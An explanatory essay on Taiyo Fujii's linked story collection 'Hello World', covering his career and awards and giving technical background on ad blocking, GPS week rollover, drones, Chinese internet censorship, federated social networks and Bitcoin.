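# Taiyo Fujii's "Hello World": ad blocking, censorship, decentralized networks and the ethics of engineers

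## Taiyo Fujii, the book and its reception

*Hello World* (ハロー・ワールド) is a collection of five linked stories by the Japanese science fiction writer Taiyo Fujii. Kodansha published it in October 2018. The stories follow Yasuhiro Fuzui, a software engineer, in a world very close to that of the late 2010s. They involve an ad blocker (software that stops a browser or app from loading advertisements), drones, a social network and digital money, and they center on how people and governments use these tools. The book won the Yoshikawa Eiji New Author Award in 2019. Only a few pages exist in English.

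### Fujii's career

Fujii, born in 1971, comes from Amami Ōshima, an island between Kyushu and Okinawa. Before he wrote fiction he worked in stage design, desktop publishing, exhibition graphics and software development, according to the biography at Future SF, an online magazine that has published him in English. That background helped with his first success, *Gene Mapper*, a novel about espionage and genetically modified crops, which he released in installments in 2012 in a digital format he had designed himself. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Fujii Taiyō* repeats a legend that he wrote the book on an iPhone. It sold more than 10,000 copies, according to a profile in The Japan Times (2015), and Hayakawa, a leading Japanese publisher of science fiction, then asked him for a full-length version, which it printed in 2013.

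His second novel, *Orbital Cloud* (2014), is a thriller about terrorists who use a swarm of space tethers, long cables that can change orbit by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. Fujii took the idea from papers by the Japanese space agency, JAXA. He later recalled that someone from JAXA came to ask him for the secret of his version while he was writing, and smiled when he explained the concept. The novel won both of Japan's main science fiction prizes: the Japan SF Grand Prize, given by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, and the Seiun Award, chosen by fans. Fujii chaired the writers' association from 2015 to 2018. By the time *Hello World* came out, he was one of the most established science fiction writers in Japan.

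*Hello World* has a single engineer deal with advertising, surveillance, control of networks and new forms of money, all subjects of Fujii's earlier fiction. *Gene Mapper* is set after a heavily policed network called TrueNet has replaced the open internet. In "Violation of the TrueNet Security Act", a short story with the same background, people wear augmented-reality contact lenses, which can alter what they see, to make the flood of advertising more bearable. *Underground Market*, first published online in 2013, deals with a government scheme to promote electronic currency. *Big Data Connect* (2015) is a police novel about criminals who choose their victims from traces left online, and about detectives who use much the same methods.

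Jonathan Clements, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on Fujii, sees the typical heroes of these books as technicians and "janitorial figures" who clean up the mess that computers have left behind, such as "zombie" apps that somebody has to shut down or old code that is like hazardous waste. Clements calls this a cynical use of cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about hackers and networks, and compares Fujii with the American novelist Neal Stephenson and the Chinese novelist Ma Boyong.

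The word "cynical" doesn't fit well with what Fujii himself says. In Viz Media's *A Positive Future Prevails in Orbital Cloud*, an interview to promote the English edition of *Orbital Cloud*, he objects to what he calls the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" plot, in which a scientist or engineer unleashes some great power through inexperience or carelessness. Real accidents, he says, don't follow this pattern. Things go wrong even when competent engineers are on the job, and many failures never become serious because engineers and scientists work hard to stop them. He argues that people who do that work do not despair of the world: "Real heroes want the future to be better than the past." He is also optimistic for a personal reason, which is that he has a son who would not have survived childbirth in the 1970s.

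Fujii has also talked this way outside the friendly setting of an interview with his own publisher. Tsundoku Reader's *東京の子、藤井 太洋 、Kadokawa 2019*, a review of his next novel, *Tokyo Nipper*, cites another interview in which he said that the world had improved in many ways over thirty years, and reports that he wants readers to feel no embarrassment about speaking idealistically. He and Clements agree on the main point, that the interesting person in a technological story is the one who has to fix it, but they disagree about the mood in which that person works.

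### The five stories

The catalogue of the National Diet Library, Japan's national library, describes a volume of 288 pages with five stories, in this order:

1. "Hello, World!" (ハロー・ワールド), in which an ad-blocking app that Fuzui has made suddenly begins to sell in Indonesia.
2. "Destination: Singularity" (行き先は特異点), in which Google's cars and Amazon's drones converge on one spot.
3. "Five-Color Revolution" (五色革命), in which a business trip to Bangkok lands Fuzui in a political movement that uses drones.
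4. "On the Shoulders of a Giant Elephant" (巨象の肩に乗って), in which Twitter opens its service to China and Fuzui responds by updating a Twitter clone.
5. "A Blessed Rain Falls" (めぐみの雨が降る), in which kidnappers seize Fuzui during a Bitcoin seminar in Malaysia.

These outlines come from the publisher's description of the paperback, which Goodreads reproduces on its page for *ハロー・ワールド*. The paperback, published on March 12, 2021, adds a sixth story about Fuzui, "Lost Baggage" (ロストバゲージ), previously available only as a Kindle e-book.

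Fujii's near-future fiction is usually set only a few years ahead. *Underground Market* looks five years beyond its publication date, and *Tokyo Nipper* looks roughly as far. *Hello World* is set even closer to the present. In its first scene, the characters discuss WWDC, Apple's annual conference for software developers, which costs $1,599 to attend and takes place in San Francisco. Apple moved the conference to San Jose in 2017, so the book seems to open slightly in the past, in 2016 or a little earlier. The companies and products have their real names, and the fictional elements are mostly events, such as Twitter's entry into China. Most of these events require no technology that an engineer of 2018 would have found strange.

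### What the title means

A beginner's first program traditionally prints the text "Hello, world". Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie made the custom famous with their textbook *The C Programming Language* (1978), whose first exercise is to print those words. In C, the line that prints them is `printf("hello, world\n");`.

The program is useless in itself, but it makes a good test. The words appear only if the compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for the machine) accepts the code and produces something the machine can run, and the result reaches the screen. If nothing appears, one of these basic steps has failed, and it is much better to discover that before writing anything complicated. This is why experienced engineers still begin with the same two words when they try a new language or device.

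Three characters in Fujii's *Hello, World!* discuss the title phrase at a restaurant. Fuzui, the narrator, is wearing a black T-shirt with "Keeper of the Code" in green across the chest and "Hello, world!" on the sleeve. When his colleague Jin Yin Wang asks about the sleeve, he tells her that the phrase is a charm engineers use to pray that all will go well. Their friend Atsushi Kuruwaze, an engineer at Google, bursts out laughing and starts to give her the proper explanation, which involves the C textbook, but Fuzui interrupts, asking him to agree that it's a charm. Fuzui has a point, because someone who types the words into a new machine hopes that everything underneath works but can't yet know whether it does.

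They find the slogan on the chest harder to translate. Fuzui offers two Japanese versions, one that means "guardian of the code" and a looser one that means roughly "I'll protect the program". Kuruwaze prefers "guardian" and says he would like to use it at work. Wang tries the phrase in Chinese, and in the Japanese text her attempt comes out as something like "the goalkeeper's program", a small joke that the English translation omits. This light conversation introduces the idea of an engineer as a protector in the first pages of a book about what happens to a program after its author releases it.

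### Fuzui and Fujii

The hero's name is very nearly the author's. In Japanese spelling, the surnames Fuzui (ふづい) and Fujii (ふじい) differ by one character. The given names look different in English, but Japanese characters commonly have more than one reading, and the characters for Yasuhiro (泰洋) can also be read "Taiyō", like Fujii's own given name (太洋). The hero is also an engineer, as Fujii used to be, so the resemblance seems deliberate.

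Fujii has said who inspired some of his earlier heroes. He based the protagonist of *Orbital Cloud* on a friend, Isana Kashiwai, who wrote a satellite tracker for Google Maps that Fujii was delighted to see on NASA's screens. He based Minami, the hero of "Violation of the TrueNet Security Act", on himself. He told Lupo in *Author Spotlight*, an interview for the magazine *Lightspeed*, that the story began when he found that his fingers still remembered an old password for his web server, and he imagined an ordinary engineer whose program runs again after decades. "I was Minami," he said. He also mentioned a Japanese social network where he used to have an account. Twitter displaced it, and his old persona there vanished. This helps explain why a social network matters so much to Fuzui in the fourth story, although these connections don't make the plots autobiographical.

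### The Yoshikawa Eiji New Author Award

The award is named after Eiji Yoshikawa (1892–1962), the historical novelist who wrote *Musashi*. A foundation also named after him runs both this award and a senior prize, which goes to "outstanding popular fiction", according to the Nippon.com guide *Japan’s Prizewinning Books of 2024*. The new author award is for writers at an earlier stage, though Fujii was in his late forties and had been publishing novels for seven years when he won.

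Novelists choose the winners of the Yoshikawa Eiji Prize for New Writers. The most recent rules available are in Kodansha's notice of the 2025 results, *第59回 吉川英治文学賞／第10回 吉川英治文庫賞／第46回 吉川英治文学新人賞／第59回 吉川英治文化賞 受賞者決定のお知らせ*. That year, a jury of five novelists, including Natsuhiko Kyōgoku and Mizuki Tsujimura, picked two winners, who each received a plaque and one million yen. The senior prize is worth three million yen.

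Kodansha published *Hello World*, and its publicity office issues these notices jointly with the foundation, so a skeptical reader might wonder whether the jury favors Kodansha's books. The jury does reward other publishers' books. In 2025 it split the prize between a title from Kodansha and one from Kadokawa, a competitor.

Fujii received the 40th award, according to Audible's *Taiyo Fujii* and the paperback's description. His biography at Future SF calls it a "mainstream literature award", which makes sense because his previous honors had come from science fiction writers and fans, while this one came from novelists who read popular fiction of every kind. The award can lead to greater recognition. Jirō Asada won it in 1995 and the Naoki Prize, Japan's best-known award for popular fiction, two years later, according to Shueisha's *第4回「渡辺淳一文学賞」受賞作決定のお知らせ* (2019). By 2025 he was on the jury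 for the senior Yoshikawa prize.

Still, general fiction was already open to science fiction writers when Fujii won the Yoshikawa award. Yoshinori Shimizu, who had written a good deal of science fiction for young adults, won it in 1988. Fujii had already published two books outside the specialist science fiction houses in 2015, *Underground Market* with Asahi Shimbun and *Big Data Connect* with Bungeishunjū. Juries for general fiction were also willing to read about technology. In January 2019 Takahiro Ueda shared the Akutagawa Prize, the leading award for up-and-coming literary writers, for *Nimrod*, a novel that looks at science and humanism with a focus on cryptocurrency (The Japan Times, 2019). The final story of *Hello World* also features Bitcoin. The Yoshikawa award is best understood as a sign that general readers had come to share an engineer's concerns.

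### Reviews and English translations

Clements again gives the fullest critical judgment in English. He posted it on his blog, Schoolgirl Milky Crisis, in *Taiyo Fujii* (2019) that September, less than a year after the book came out, and it still stands in the encyclopedia. He admires how the book develops Fujii's earlier idea of lenses that block advertising. In *Hello World* the filter can also remove government propaganda, and its users suddenly see their own country differently. Clements calls the result a "conceptual breakthrough", the encyclopedia's term for a moment when characters discover that the world is not what they had thought. This is high praise, because science fiction critics tend to regard such moments as one of the things the genre does best.

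The praise is also for only one idea. Clements describes the whole book as a story about hackers and an ad blocker with revolutionary effects in several foreign states. The publisher's description connects the ad blocker only with the first story and gives the other four different subjects, so someone who knew *Hello World* only from the encyclopedia would not expect the drones, the social network or the kidnapping.

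The paperback's description says the original edition reached number one on Amazon. This is advertising copy that doesn't specify which of Amazon's many rankings it means or for how long, so it shows a strong start and little more. The book has received little attention among English speakers. On the book-rating site Goodreads, it has one rating, four stars out of five, and no written reviews.

The reason is that hardly anyone who doesn't know Japanese can read it. A fair amount of Fujii's other work is available in English. Jim Hubbert translated *Gene Mapper* in 2015 and Timothy Silver translated *Orbital Cloud* in 2017, and several short stories have also appeared, including "A Fair War" and "Just Like Migratory Birds". The only part of *Hello World* in English is an excerpt that Reiko Seri and Doc Kane translated in 2020 for Maplopo, a small literary venture in Kobe. It appears in Maplopo's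 *Monday Musings* series, which sets passages of Japanese literature beside their English versions for people learning the language. The excerpt covers the conversation about the T-shirt on pages 8 to 10 and ends before Fuzui mentions his ad blocker.

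## The ad blocker and the drones: the first three stories

### "Hello, World!"

The two engineers at lunch in the opening scene are friends with very different careers. Kuruwaze's employer, Google, paid for him to attend Apple's developer conference. Fuzui, who is openly envious, got his "Keeper of the Code" T-shirt as a souvenir from someone else who went. In the story, the trip from Japan costs more than 500,000 yen. The five thousand engineers who attend can choose from over a hundred official sessions, and still give up sleep to hold unofficial events around San Francisco.

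The slogan on the shirt has two meanings in English, because a "code" can be a program or a set of rules about how to behave. Fuzui's looser Japanese version, "I'll protect the program", keeps only the first meaning. Someone who guards code in that sense fixes its bugs and keeps intruders out, but doesn't have to ask what it does to the people who use it. Kuruwaze wants to use the word "guardian" at work, and Fuzui replies, "You?" This may only be teasing, but it is ironic because Google earns most of its money from advertising and Fuzui has written an app that removes ads.

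On Goodreads, the publisher promises an astonishing fact behind the app's sudden sales in Indonesia and lists censorship and secret filming among the story's subjects. The fact is presumably the filtering of government propaganda, which Clements mentions in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction along with the filtering of fake news, spam and subliminal advertising (messages too brief or faint to notice consciously). Neither Clements nor the publisher reveals the ending, including what Fuzui decides to do about his app once he learns the fact.

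The premise is fairly plausible, because an ordinary ad blocker can remove a government's messages even if its maker never thought about politics.

### How a phone's ad blocker works

This part is about real technology, not the plot. A web page reaches a phone in pieces. The main file contains the text, along with the addresses of everything else that belongs on the page, such as photographs, fonts and advertisements. The advertisements often come from a separate company's server. A blocker takes advantage of this:

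1. The browser downloads the main file and finds the addresses of the other pieces.
2. Before it requests each piece, it compares the address with a list of rules.
3. If a rule matches, the browser doesn't send the request, so the advertisement never reaches the phone. If no rule matches, the piece loads as usual.

Apple opened Safari, the iPhone's browser, to blockers of this kind in 2015, around when the story seems to take place. The app supplies the list and Safari does the matching. One such app, Roman Shevtsov's *Ad Block Multi*, offers 21 lists that users can combine, including regional ones, according to its App Store page. The app converts the chosen lists once into a compact form that Safari can reuse without rereading the rules. One person can make and sell a product this small, as Fuzui does.

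Other blockers work one step earlier, when the phone looks up a server's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) to get its numerical address. Blocka AB's *Blokada* blocks these lookups, so it covers every app on the phone, not only the browser. The method is cruder because it can only block or allow a whole domain name, not a single page of a website.

To see what a rule can and can't do, take an invented one in the notation that many lists use:

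`||ads.example^`

The two bars match the name that follows and any subdomains, and the caret marks where the name ends. The rule therefore blocks all requests to ads.example. Suppose someone with this rule opens a newspaper article about a new dam, and the government has paid for publicity about the dam.

| Address | What it would show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `news.example/dam` | The newspaper's article | Loads |
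| `ads.example/banner/101` | An advertisement for shampoo | Blocked |
| `ads.example/banner/102` | A ministry's message in praise of the dam | Blocked |
| `news.example/notice/7` | The same message, stored on the newspaper's own server | Loads |

The blocker blocks both the shampoo ad and the ministry's message because they come from the same server. Its rule doesn't refer to what either one says or whether it is true. If the newspaper stores the ministry's message itself, the message gets through unchanged. An ad blocker could therefore remove a good deal of propaganda by accident in a country where the government buys ad space from the same companies as everyone else.

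A blocker that works from a list of addresses would do much less about propaganda that travels as ordinary posts. A false story on a social network usually comes from the same servers as a friend's wedding photographs, so the blocker would have to block both or neither. A real blocker would therefore be of limited use against, for instance, the military disinformation about activists and journalists that Amnesty International's *Indonesia* (2026) describes. In Clements's summary, Fujii's filter also removes fake news, which seems to be more than a list of addresses can do.

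Suppose someone adds a second rule, `||news.example^`. The browser applies it exactly as it applied the first and blocks the whole newspaper, including its article on the dam. The software that removes propaganda can therefore also remove journalism. The important questions are who writes the list and whether the reader can see it and turn it off.

Few readers could check a real blocklist. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek profiled the volunteers behind Pi-hole, a program that blocks ads across a home network. One of them, who goes by WaLLy3K, spent 10 to 15 hours a week on the project and curated lists so long that another developer called him "Mr. Insane Lists". Anyone who took all his recommendations would block about 2.6 million domains (names such as ads.example). Looking at each for one second would take thirty days without sleep.

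WaLLy3K objects to the way companies collect personal information, and says that "it comes down to consent". The objection is fair, but someone who installs 2.6 million rules has consented to them only in a loose sense, by trusting the person who chose them. WaLLy3K also dislikes "visual clutter", which is a matter of taste.

### What Fuzui could know and control

If Fuzui's app works like the real ones in Safari, he knew the rules and how the browser would apply them. He could see from his sales figures that something was happening in Indonesia. But to protect users' privacy, Safari doesn't report to the app which pages they visit, so he couldn't see what was disappearing from their screens or learn what his product did for them.

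He controls the list, the updates and whether the app stays on sale, but none of these lets him stay out of politics once he knows about the propaganda. If he leaves the rules alone, the app goes on changing what Indonesians see of their government. If he exempts the government's messages, he helps the government, and withdrawing the app would have much the same effect. He could also add rules aimed at propaganda, but then he would be deciding what counts as propaganda in a country where he doesn't live.

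There is an argument for exempting at least some official messages. Not everything a state publishes is propaganda, and Indonesia has frequent earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. A rule that removes praise for a dam may also remove an evacuation notice if the disaster agency buys ad space from the same company. The app could let users choose among several lists, with clear descriptions of what each removes. The engineer would still have to choose the default list, and many people never change default settings.

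The publisher describes the book as Fuzui's fight, using knowledge and technical skill, against threats to internet freedom, so he probably does not simply oblige a government that wants its messages back.

### Ad blocking in 2025 and 2026

A lone developer like Fuzui would now have larger competitors. In *We Make Money From Ads, But Here's Why Ad Blocking Matters*, Fisher (2025) reports from a conference in Cyprus where the speakers included people from the browser makers Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox and from the ad-blocking companies AdGuard, Ghostery and eyeo. Fisher runs Techlore, a privacy media project that earns money from advertising.

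Users still have to trust the blocker's maker. Many blockers have permission to intercept all of a person's web traffic, as Tori (2026) warns in *Why Everyone Should Use an Ad Blocker (AdGuard Interview)*, so a dishonest maker could spy on people who installed the blocker to avoid being tracked. Apple has introduced a method that lets blockers work across the whole iPhone without seeing the traffic. AdGuard's founder, Andrey Meshkov, explains it in the company's *Techlore interviews*. AdGuard has a product to sell, but the method does address the danger of spying. However, whoever writes the list still decides what people don't see.

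### The lenses in "Violation of the TrueNet Security Act"

Fujii had already written about a filter, the contact lenses in "Violation of the TrueNet Security Act". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction stresses that the wearers want to deaden their view of the world, whereas augmented reality normally promises to improve it. Both the lenses and the ad blocker remove messages that somebody paid to put there. When Fujii changes the sender from a company to a state, blocking the messages becomes a political act instead of a convenience.

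Minami, the ordinary engineer of the earlier story, moves between the physical city, TrueNet and the old internet, which has run wild. In Lupo's reading, he feels old and obsolete for much of the story, which ends in renewal for him and his society. Fujii told her he built these layers to show that "we are living in a layered world already, and some worlds have sunk". He said he wanted to show how people can "stand resolutely in a technology-flooded world".

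Fuzui is ordinary in the same way, with a souvenir T-shirt and a small app that has no large company behind it. But his app has consequences while it is still new, and he has to work out what it is doing as people buy it, whereas Minami's program resurfaces after its author has had decades to think about it.

### "Destination: Singularity"

The second story is older than the book. Nozomi Ōmori and Sanzō Kusaka included it in their anthology of the best Japanese science fiction of 2016, which Tokyo Sogensha published in July 2017. The anthology has 19 pieces, three of them manga, according to the National Diet Library's catalogue. The editors put Fujii's story first and named the anthology after it, so the story had a good reputation among science fiction readers more than a year before *Hello World* appeared.

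In the story, Google's cars and Amazon's drones gather in one place, one after another. The title could refer to two kinds of singularity. Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University (2015) explains the kind familiar from discussions of artificial intelligence in *人類とICTの未来*, a special feature in the magazine of Japan's main computing society. He describes a future in which computers become more intelligent than people and take over scientific progress. Progress then becomes explosive, and problems that had looked insoluble are solved within a few years. The singularity is the turning point in the curve of progress. The feature's subtitle is a question about whether it is thirty years away.

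The Japanese term for "technological singularity" is *gijutsuteki tokuiten*. Fujii's title uses only *tokuiten*, an older term from mathematics and physics for a point where the normal rules break down. A simple example is the formula 1/x, which has a value for every number except zero. As x shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the result grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

Another example from mathematics is closer to the plot. Imagine a flat plain where every vehicle obeys one rule: head for the center, at a speed proportional to your distance from it. With the center at (0, 0), the rule is

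dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y

and a vehicle that starts at (4, 2) is at (4e⁻ᵗ, 2e⁻ᵗ) after time t. It reaches about (1.47, 0.74) at t = 1 and (0.20, 0.10) at t = 3. Vehicles from every other starting point close in on the center in the same way. Everywhere else on the plain the rule gives a direction to travel, but at the center it gives none. Mathematicians call this a singular point, and in Japanese it is again *tokuiten*.

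The title also sounds rather like a car's navigation system announcing its destination. All this suggests that Fujii mainly means the place where the machines collect and stop behaving normally. He must have expected readers to think of artificial intelligence as well, since driverless machines that assemble without an order would look, to a nervous observer, as if they had begun to make their own plans. The mathematical sense suggests a more ordinary explanation, in which each machine follows its instructions correctly and the instructions lead to the same point.

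The two companies are competitors, so their vehicles are unlikely to run the same software. A fault that affected both would probably lie in something else they both depend on, possibly satellite positioning, though the publisher's description doesn't mention it. GPS, the American system, has a real weakness that shows how a single small flaw can affect many unrelated machines at once.

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number. The original signal gives this number ten binary digits, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, from 0 to 1,023. After week 1,023 the counter returns to zero, like a car's odometer that has run out of digits. The interval is

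1,024 × 7 = 7,168 days, or about 19.6 years.

The GPS week count began on January 6, 1980, so it returned to zero in August 1999 and again in April 2019, six months after *Hello World* came out. It will do so next in November 2038. A receiver whose programmers forgot about this would have mistaken April 7, 2019 for August 22, 1999. Newer GPS signals use thirteen binary digits, so the count runs for about 157 years before returning to zero.

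A wrong date doesn't usually change the position a satellite receiver calculates. The receiver finds its position by timing signals from several satellites, so it needs to know where they are. If it calculates their orbits from stored data for the wrong date, it will search the wrong part of the sky and may fail to find its position or get it badly wrong. Even this would tend to scatter vehicles. They would gather only if the errors sent them all to the same coordinates, which can happen when software treats a missing position as zero. Faulty records accumulate at zero latitude and zero longitude, an empty patch of sea off West Africa that mapmakers jokingly call "Null Island".

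Fuzui is in a very different position here than in "Hello, World!". The cars belong to Google and the drones to Amazon, so he can't correct their software or order them to leave. But as an engineer he knows how such machines navigate, so he can look for a cause that the two fleets share, where someone else might see a conspiracy or an awakening.

### "Five-Color Revolution"

In the third story, Fuzui is in Bangkok on business when he gets caught up in a political movement that uses drones. The publisher's description on Goodreads uses the Japanese verb *makikomarete shimau*, which means to get entangled in something, with an ending that suggests regret or bad luck. Fuzui doesn't travel to Thailand as an activist, and at first he doesn't choose a side.

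When Fujii published the book, Thailand had been under military rule since a coup in May 2014, and the government banned political gatherings of five or more people. The two main opposing camps in Thai politics had worn yellow shirts and red shirts since the 2000s. "Color revolution" is a general name for popular uprisings such as Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004. Fujii's title seems to play on both the shirts and the term, and five colors may suggest a movement broader than either Thai camp.

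Drones suit a protest under such a ban because the person in control doesn't have to stand in the street. The common type has four rotors and an onboard computer that measures the aircraft's tilt and movement many times a second and compares them with the pilot's commands. The computer speeds up all four rotors to make the drone climb. Speeding up only the rear pair tips the aircraft forward, so that part of the lift pushes it ahead. A pilot can steer by hand or give the computer a list of coordinates and let the drone fly the route alone.

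Such a drone can carry a camera above a crowd and show how many people came, which governments and organizers often dispute. It can also film what the police do, and the police can fly the same model to identify people in the crowd. Like the ad blocker, the drone works equally well for both sides, and much of what it does depends on a list, here a list of places to fly. Some manufacturers add a second list, a map of forbidden zones around airports and other sensitive sites that the drone will not enter. An engineer who writes or removes that map decides where both a movement and its opponents can fly.

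Fuzui knows what such machines can do, but he controls neither the movement nor the government. He can decide only whether to lend his skills and how far to go. In "Hello, World!" he stayed in Japan while his product went abroad. In Bangkok he is there in person, alongside the people who will bear the consequences if the protest goes wrong. Unlike local members of a movement, he is a visitor and can try to fly home.

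## Chinese censorship, decentralized networks and blockchain: the last two stories

### "On the Shoulders of a Giant Elephant"

In the fourth story, Fuzui works on a Twitter clone called Oxpecker. When Twitter opens its service to China, he updates the clone to protect internet freedom, according to the publisher's description on Goodreads. China has blocked Twitter (now X) since 2009, and it doesn't normally admit a foreign social network unless the company agrees to censor its users. This is probably why Fuzui treats Twitter's arrival as a threat.

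The title alters Isaac Newton's line about seeing further by standing on the shoulders of giants, replacing the giant (*kyojin*) with a giant elephant (*kyozō*). The elephant is probably Mastodon, free software for running a social network, which shares its name with an extinct relative of the elephant. Many of Fujii's first readers would have known Mastodon, because it had caught on quickly in Japan in the spring of 2017. The oxpecker, a small African bird that rides on buffalo and rhinos and eats their ticks, would represent a clone that used Mastodon's code.

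### How China censors the internet

China censors the internet at its border and inside its internet companies. International traffic passes through a small number of gateways, where a filtering system known as the Great Firewall works rather like an ad blocker for the whole country. When someone looks up the address of a forbidden site, the system can send back a false answer before the true one arrives. It can drop all traffic to the site's numerical address. It can also read the site's name, which browsers usually send unencrypted at the start of a secure connection, and cut the connection. The user sees only a page that fails to load.

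China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026) recounts how the firewall grew from a list of blocked websites into something much more complex. The firewall has never needed to be perfect. In 2010, a Harvard research center estimated that fewer than 3% of people in countries such as China used tools to get around the blocks. The best known of these tools, the virtual private network, carries traffic through an encrypted connection to a computer abroad. Most people switched to Chinese services such as Baidu and Weibo, which suited them at least as well as Google and Twitter did. The figure is old, but it points to a serious difficulty for Fuzui, because a censor can ignore the few people who would go looking for Oxpecker if everyone else is content with Weibo.

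On the Chinese services, the companies themselves censor posts. China bans Twitter and WhatsApp, and people can't post freely on the domestic equivalents, Weibo and WeChat, as the magazine Strange Horizons points out. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, a company must check its users' real identities, delete prohibited posts, keep records of them and report them to the authorities. Software typically holds back posts that contain sensitive words, and employees review the doubtful ones. The police can ask the company who wrote a post.

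If Twitter entered China on these terms, people there could read it without any special tool, but Twitter would have to know who they were and delete their posts. This was plausible. LinkedIn, the American network for professional contacts, opened a censored Chinese version in 2014 and kept its social features running there until 2021. In August 2018, two months before *Hello World* came out, news broke that Google was secretly working on a censored search engine for China.

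Companies that make such deals argue that a restricted service is better for Chinese users than none. This is reasonable if the restrictions stay in China, but they may not. In 2020, after complaints from the Chinese government, Zoom suspended the accounts of activists in the United States and Hong Kong who had held online meetings about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A company with business in China could lose it if users elsewhere offend the government, so Twitter's entry could affect users in Tokyo as well as Shanghai.

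### How linked servers exchange posts

Mastodon has no head office that could make a deal of this kind for the whole network. Mastodon's *Reimagining online discourse* describes the nonprofit that leads the software's development as part of "a vast network of organizations building on social web technology". Anyone can install the software on a server, and each server has its own domain, operator and rules. The result is a decentralized social network that nobody owns as a whole, where people on separately run servers can follow and message one another.

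Suppose Mei has an account at `plum.example` and wants to follow Ken, whose account is at `pine.example`.

1. Mei searches for Ken's full address, `@ken@pine.example`, which includes the name of his server, much as an email address does.
2. Her server sends his server a request to follow him, and his server adds her to his list of followers.
3. When Ken publishes a post, his server sends a copy to each server where he has followers. If he has 500 followers on 40 servers, it sends 40 copies.
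4. Mei's server stores its copy and shows it to her.

Mei never connects to Ken's server. If she lives in China, both servers are abroad, and the firewall blocks only `pine.example`, she will still see Ken's posts, because the two servers exchange them outside China. The censor has to block her own server to stop her from seeing them.

The benefit depends on how people spread themselves across the servers. Take 3,000 people in China who want to talk to one another, and a censor who blocks a single domain:

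| Where the 3,000 have accounts | Domain the censor blocks | People cut off | Pairs who can still talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's network | The company's | 3,000 | 0% |
| Three linked servers, 1,000 on each | Any one of the three | 1,000 | 44% |
| Three linked servers, with 2,400, 300 and 300 | The largest | 2,400 | 4% |

The last column is roughly the square of the share of people who still have a server, so (2/3)² gives 44% and (1/5)² gives 4%. With three equal servers, the censor silences a third of the people, who can open new accounts on the other two. When most people use one server, the censor does almost as well as it would against a single company.

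### How well the idea holds up

Real networks look more like the last row of the table than the middle one. Aravindh Raman and colleagues measured Mastodon in *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) and found that a small share of the servers held most of the users. Newcomers tend to join a server they have heard of, which makes it even better known. Server sizes were still very uneven in 2026. According to mastodon.help, a directory of Mastodon servers, one general-purpose Japanese server had 18,131 accounts in January, 1,610 of them active in the previous month. Taiyo Fujii's own Japanese-language server, also listed there, had three accounts in November, only one of them active.

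Fujii's account there dates from November 5, 2022, nine days after Elon Musk bought Twitter. By November 2026, his server had come across 20,931 others. A censor could block that many, since the ad-blocking lists that Pi-hole's WaLLy3K recommended were more than a hundred times as long. Anyone can set up a new server with a new name in an afternoon, and the censor then has to find it. But its future users have to find it too, and an address that spreads widely enough to reach them will probably reach the censor.

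Apart from blocking, users face the danger that a server's operator can read any message on it that lacks end-to-end encryption (which only the sender and recipient can unlock). When Fujii wrote the book, no private message on Mastodon had this encryption. Operators are also subject to the law where they live. Fujii tells visitors that his server is in Oregon and subject to the state's laws, and that he tries to comply with Japanese law as well. The mastodon.help entry for a server that Mastodon's own organization runs lists a company registration in Berlin and two managing directors. Chinese police can't simply give orders to people in Oregon or Berlin, but an operator who lives in China, or has family there, is in a much weaker position.

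Every operator can also censor. The organization's server publishes a list of other servers it has cut off, with reasons such as spam and hate speech. Another server, octodon.social, has suspended Fujii's server. The suspension affects only octodon.social's users, and unlike people in China, who can't choose a different firewall, they can open an account elsewhere if they want to read Fujii.

Some engineers have tried to build networks without an operator. Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, worked in the early 2000s on Freenet, which she describes as a way around the Great Firewall. Freenet divides files into encrypted pieces and stores them on its users' computers. It therefore has no main server to block, and the people who store the pieces can't easily tell what they contain. Freenet protects its users better than Mastodon does, but it is slower and demands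 more of them. Tang remembers that the firewall "wasn't great at all in its beginning", but it has improved a good deal since.

Linked servers only partly serve Oxpecker's purpose. They prevent one company from bargaining away everyone's freedom at once, and they give a blocked user somewhere else to go. But they can't make a large number of people in China want to leave Weibo, and each user has to trust a new person, the one who runs their server.

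### "A Blessed Rain Falls" and money without a bank

The last story moves from messages to money. Fuzui is at a seminar on Bitcoin in Malaysia when kidnappers seize him.

Bitcoin is digital money with no bank or company in charge. Computers can copy anything digital, so the system needs a way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A bank does this by keeping the official record of who has what. Bitcoin instead uses a blockchain, a shared record of transactions, kept in many copies, that no single party can rewrite.

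To pay Ben one coin, Aya signs the payment with a secret key and sends it to the network. Computers called miners gather recent payments into a block and compete to solve a puzzle that takes an enormous number of guesses. The winner adds the block to the record, and the other computers check it and update their copies. Each block includes a kind of fingerprint of the block before it, so to erase Aya's payment, someone would have to solve the puzzle again for that block and all later ones, faster than everyone else was adding new blocks.

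The winner also receives some new coins, and this is the only way Bitcoin issues money. The reward started at 50 coins per block, and it halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. The total can therefore never exceed

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21 million coins.

When *Hello World* came out, the reward for mining a Bitcoin block was 12.5 coins, or about 1,800 new coins a day at one block every ten minutes. Since 2024 the reward has been 3.125 coins.

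Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, chose these numbers before the system started in January 2009. Every participant's software enforces them. If a miner awards itself 100 coins, the other computers reject the block. People who want a different rule have to persuade others to install different software, and if only some agree, the currency splits in two. This happened in 2017, when a group that wanted larger blocks created Bitcoin Cash.

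Nakamoto's rule was a political choice as well as a technical one. It issued half of all the bitcoins that will ever exist in the first four years, when very few people had heard of Bitcoin. A different designer could have divided new coins equally among all users, though that would require a way to stop one person from claiming a thousand shares. A government could also run a digital currency on a blockchain and keep the right to issue as much as it liked. Knowing that a currency uses a blockchain therefore isn't enough to tell who controls its supply.

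Supporters such as Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group, see Bitcoin as a defense against oppressive governments. In the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Alex Gladstein*, Fridman says that people can use money to amass power, and that decentralizing money can help others resist that power. A government can order a bank to freeze a dissident's account, but Bitcoin has no central operator to receive such an order.

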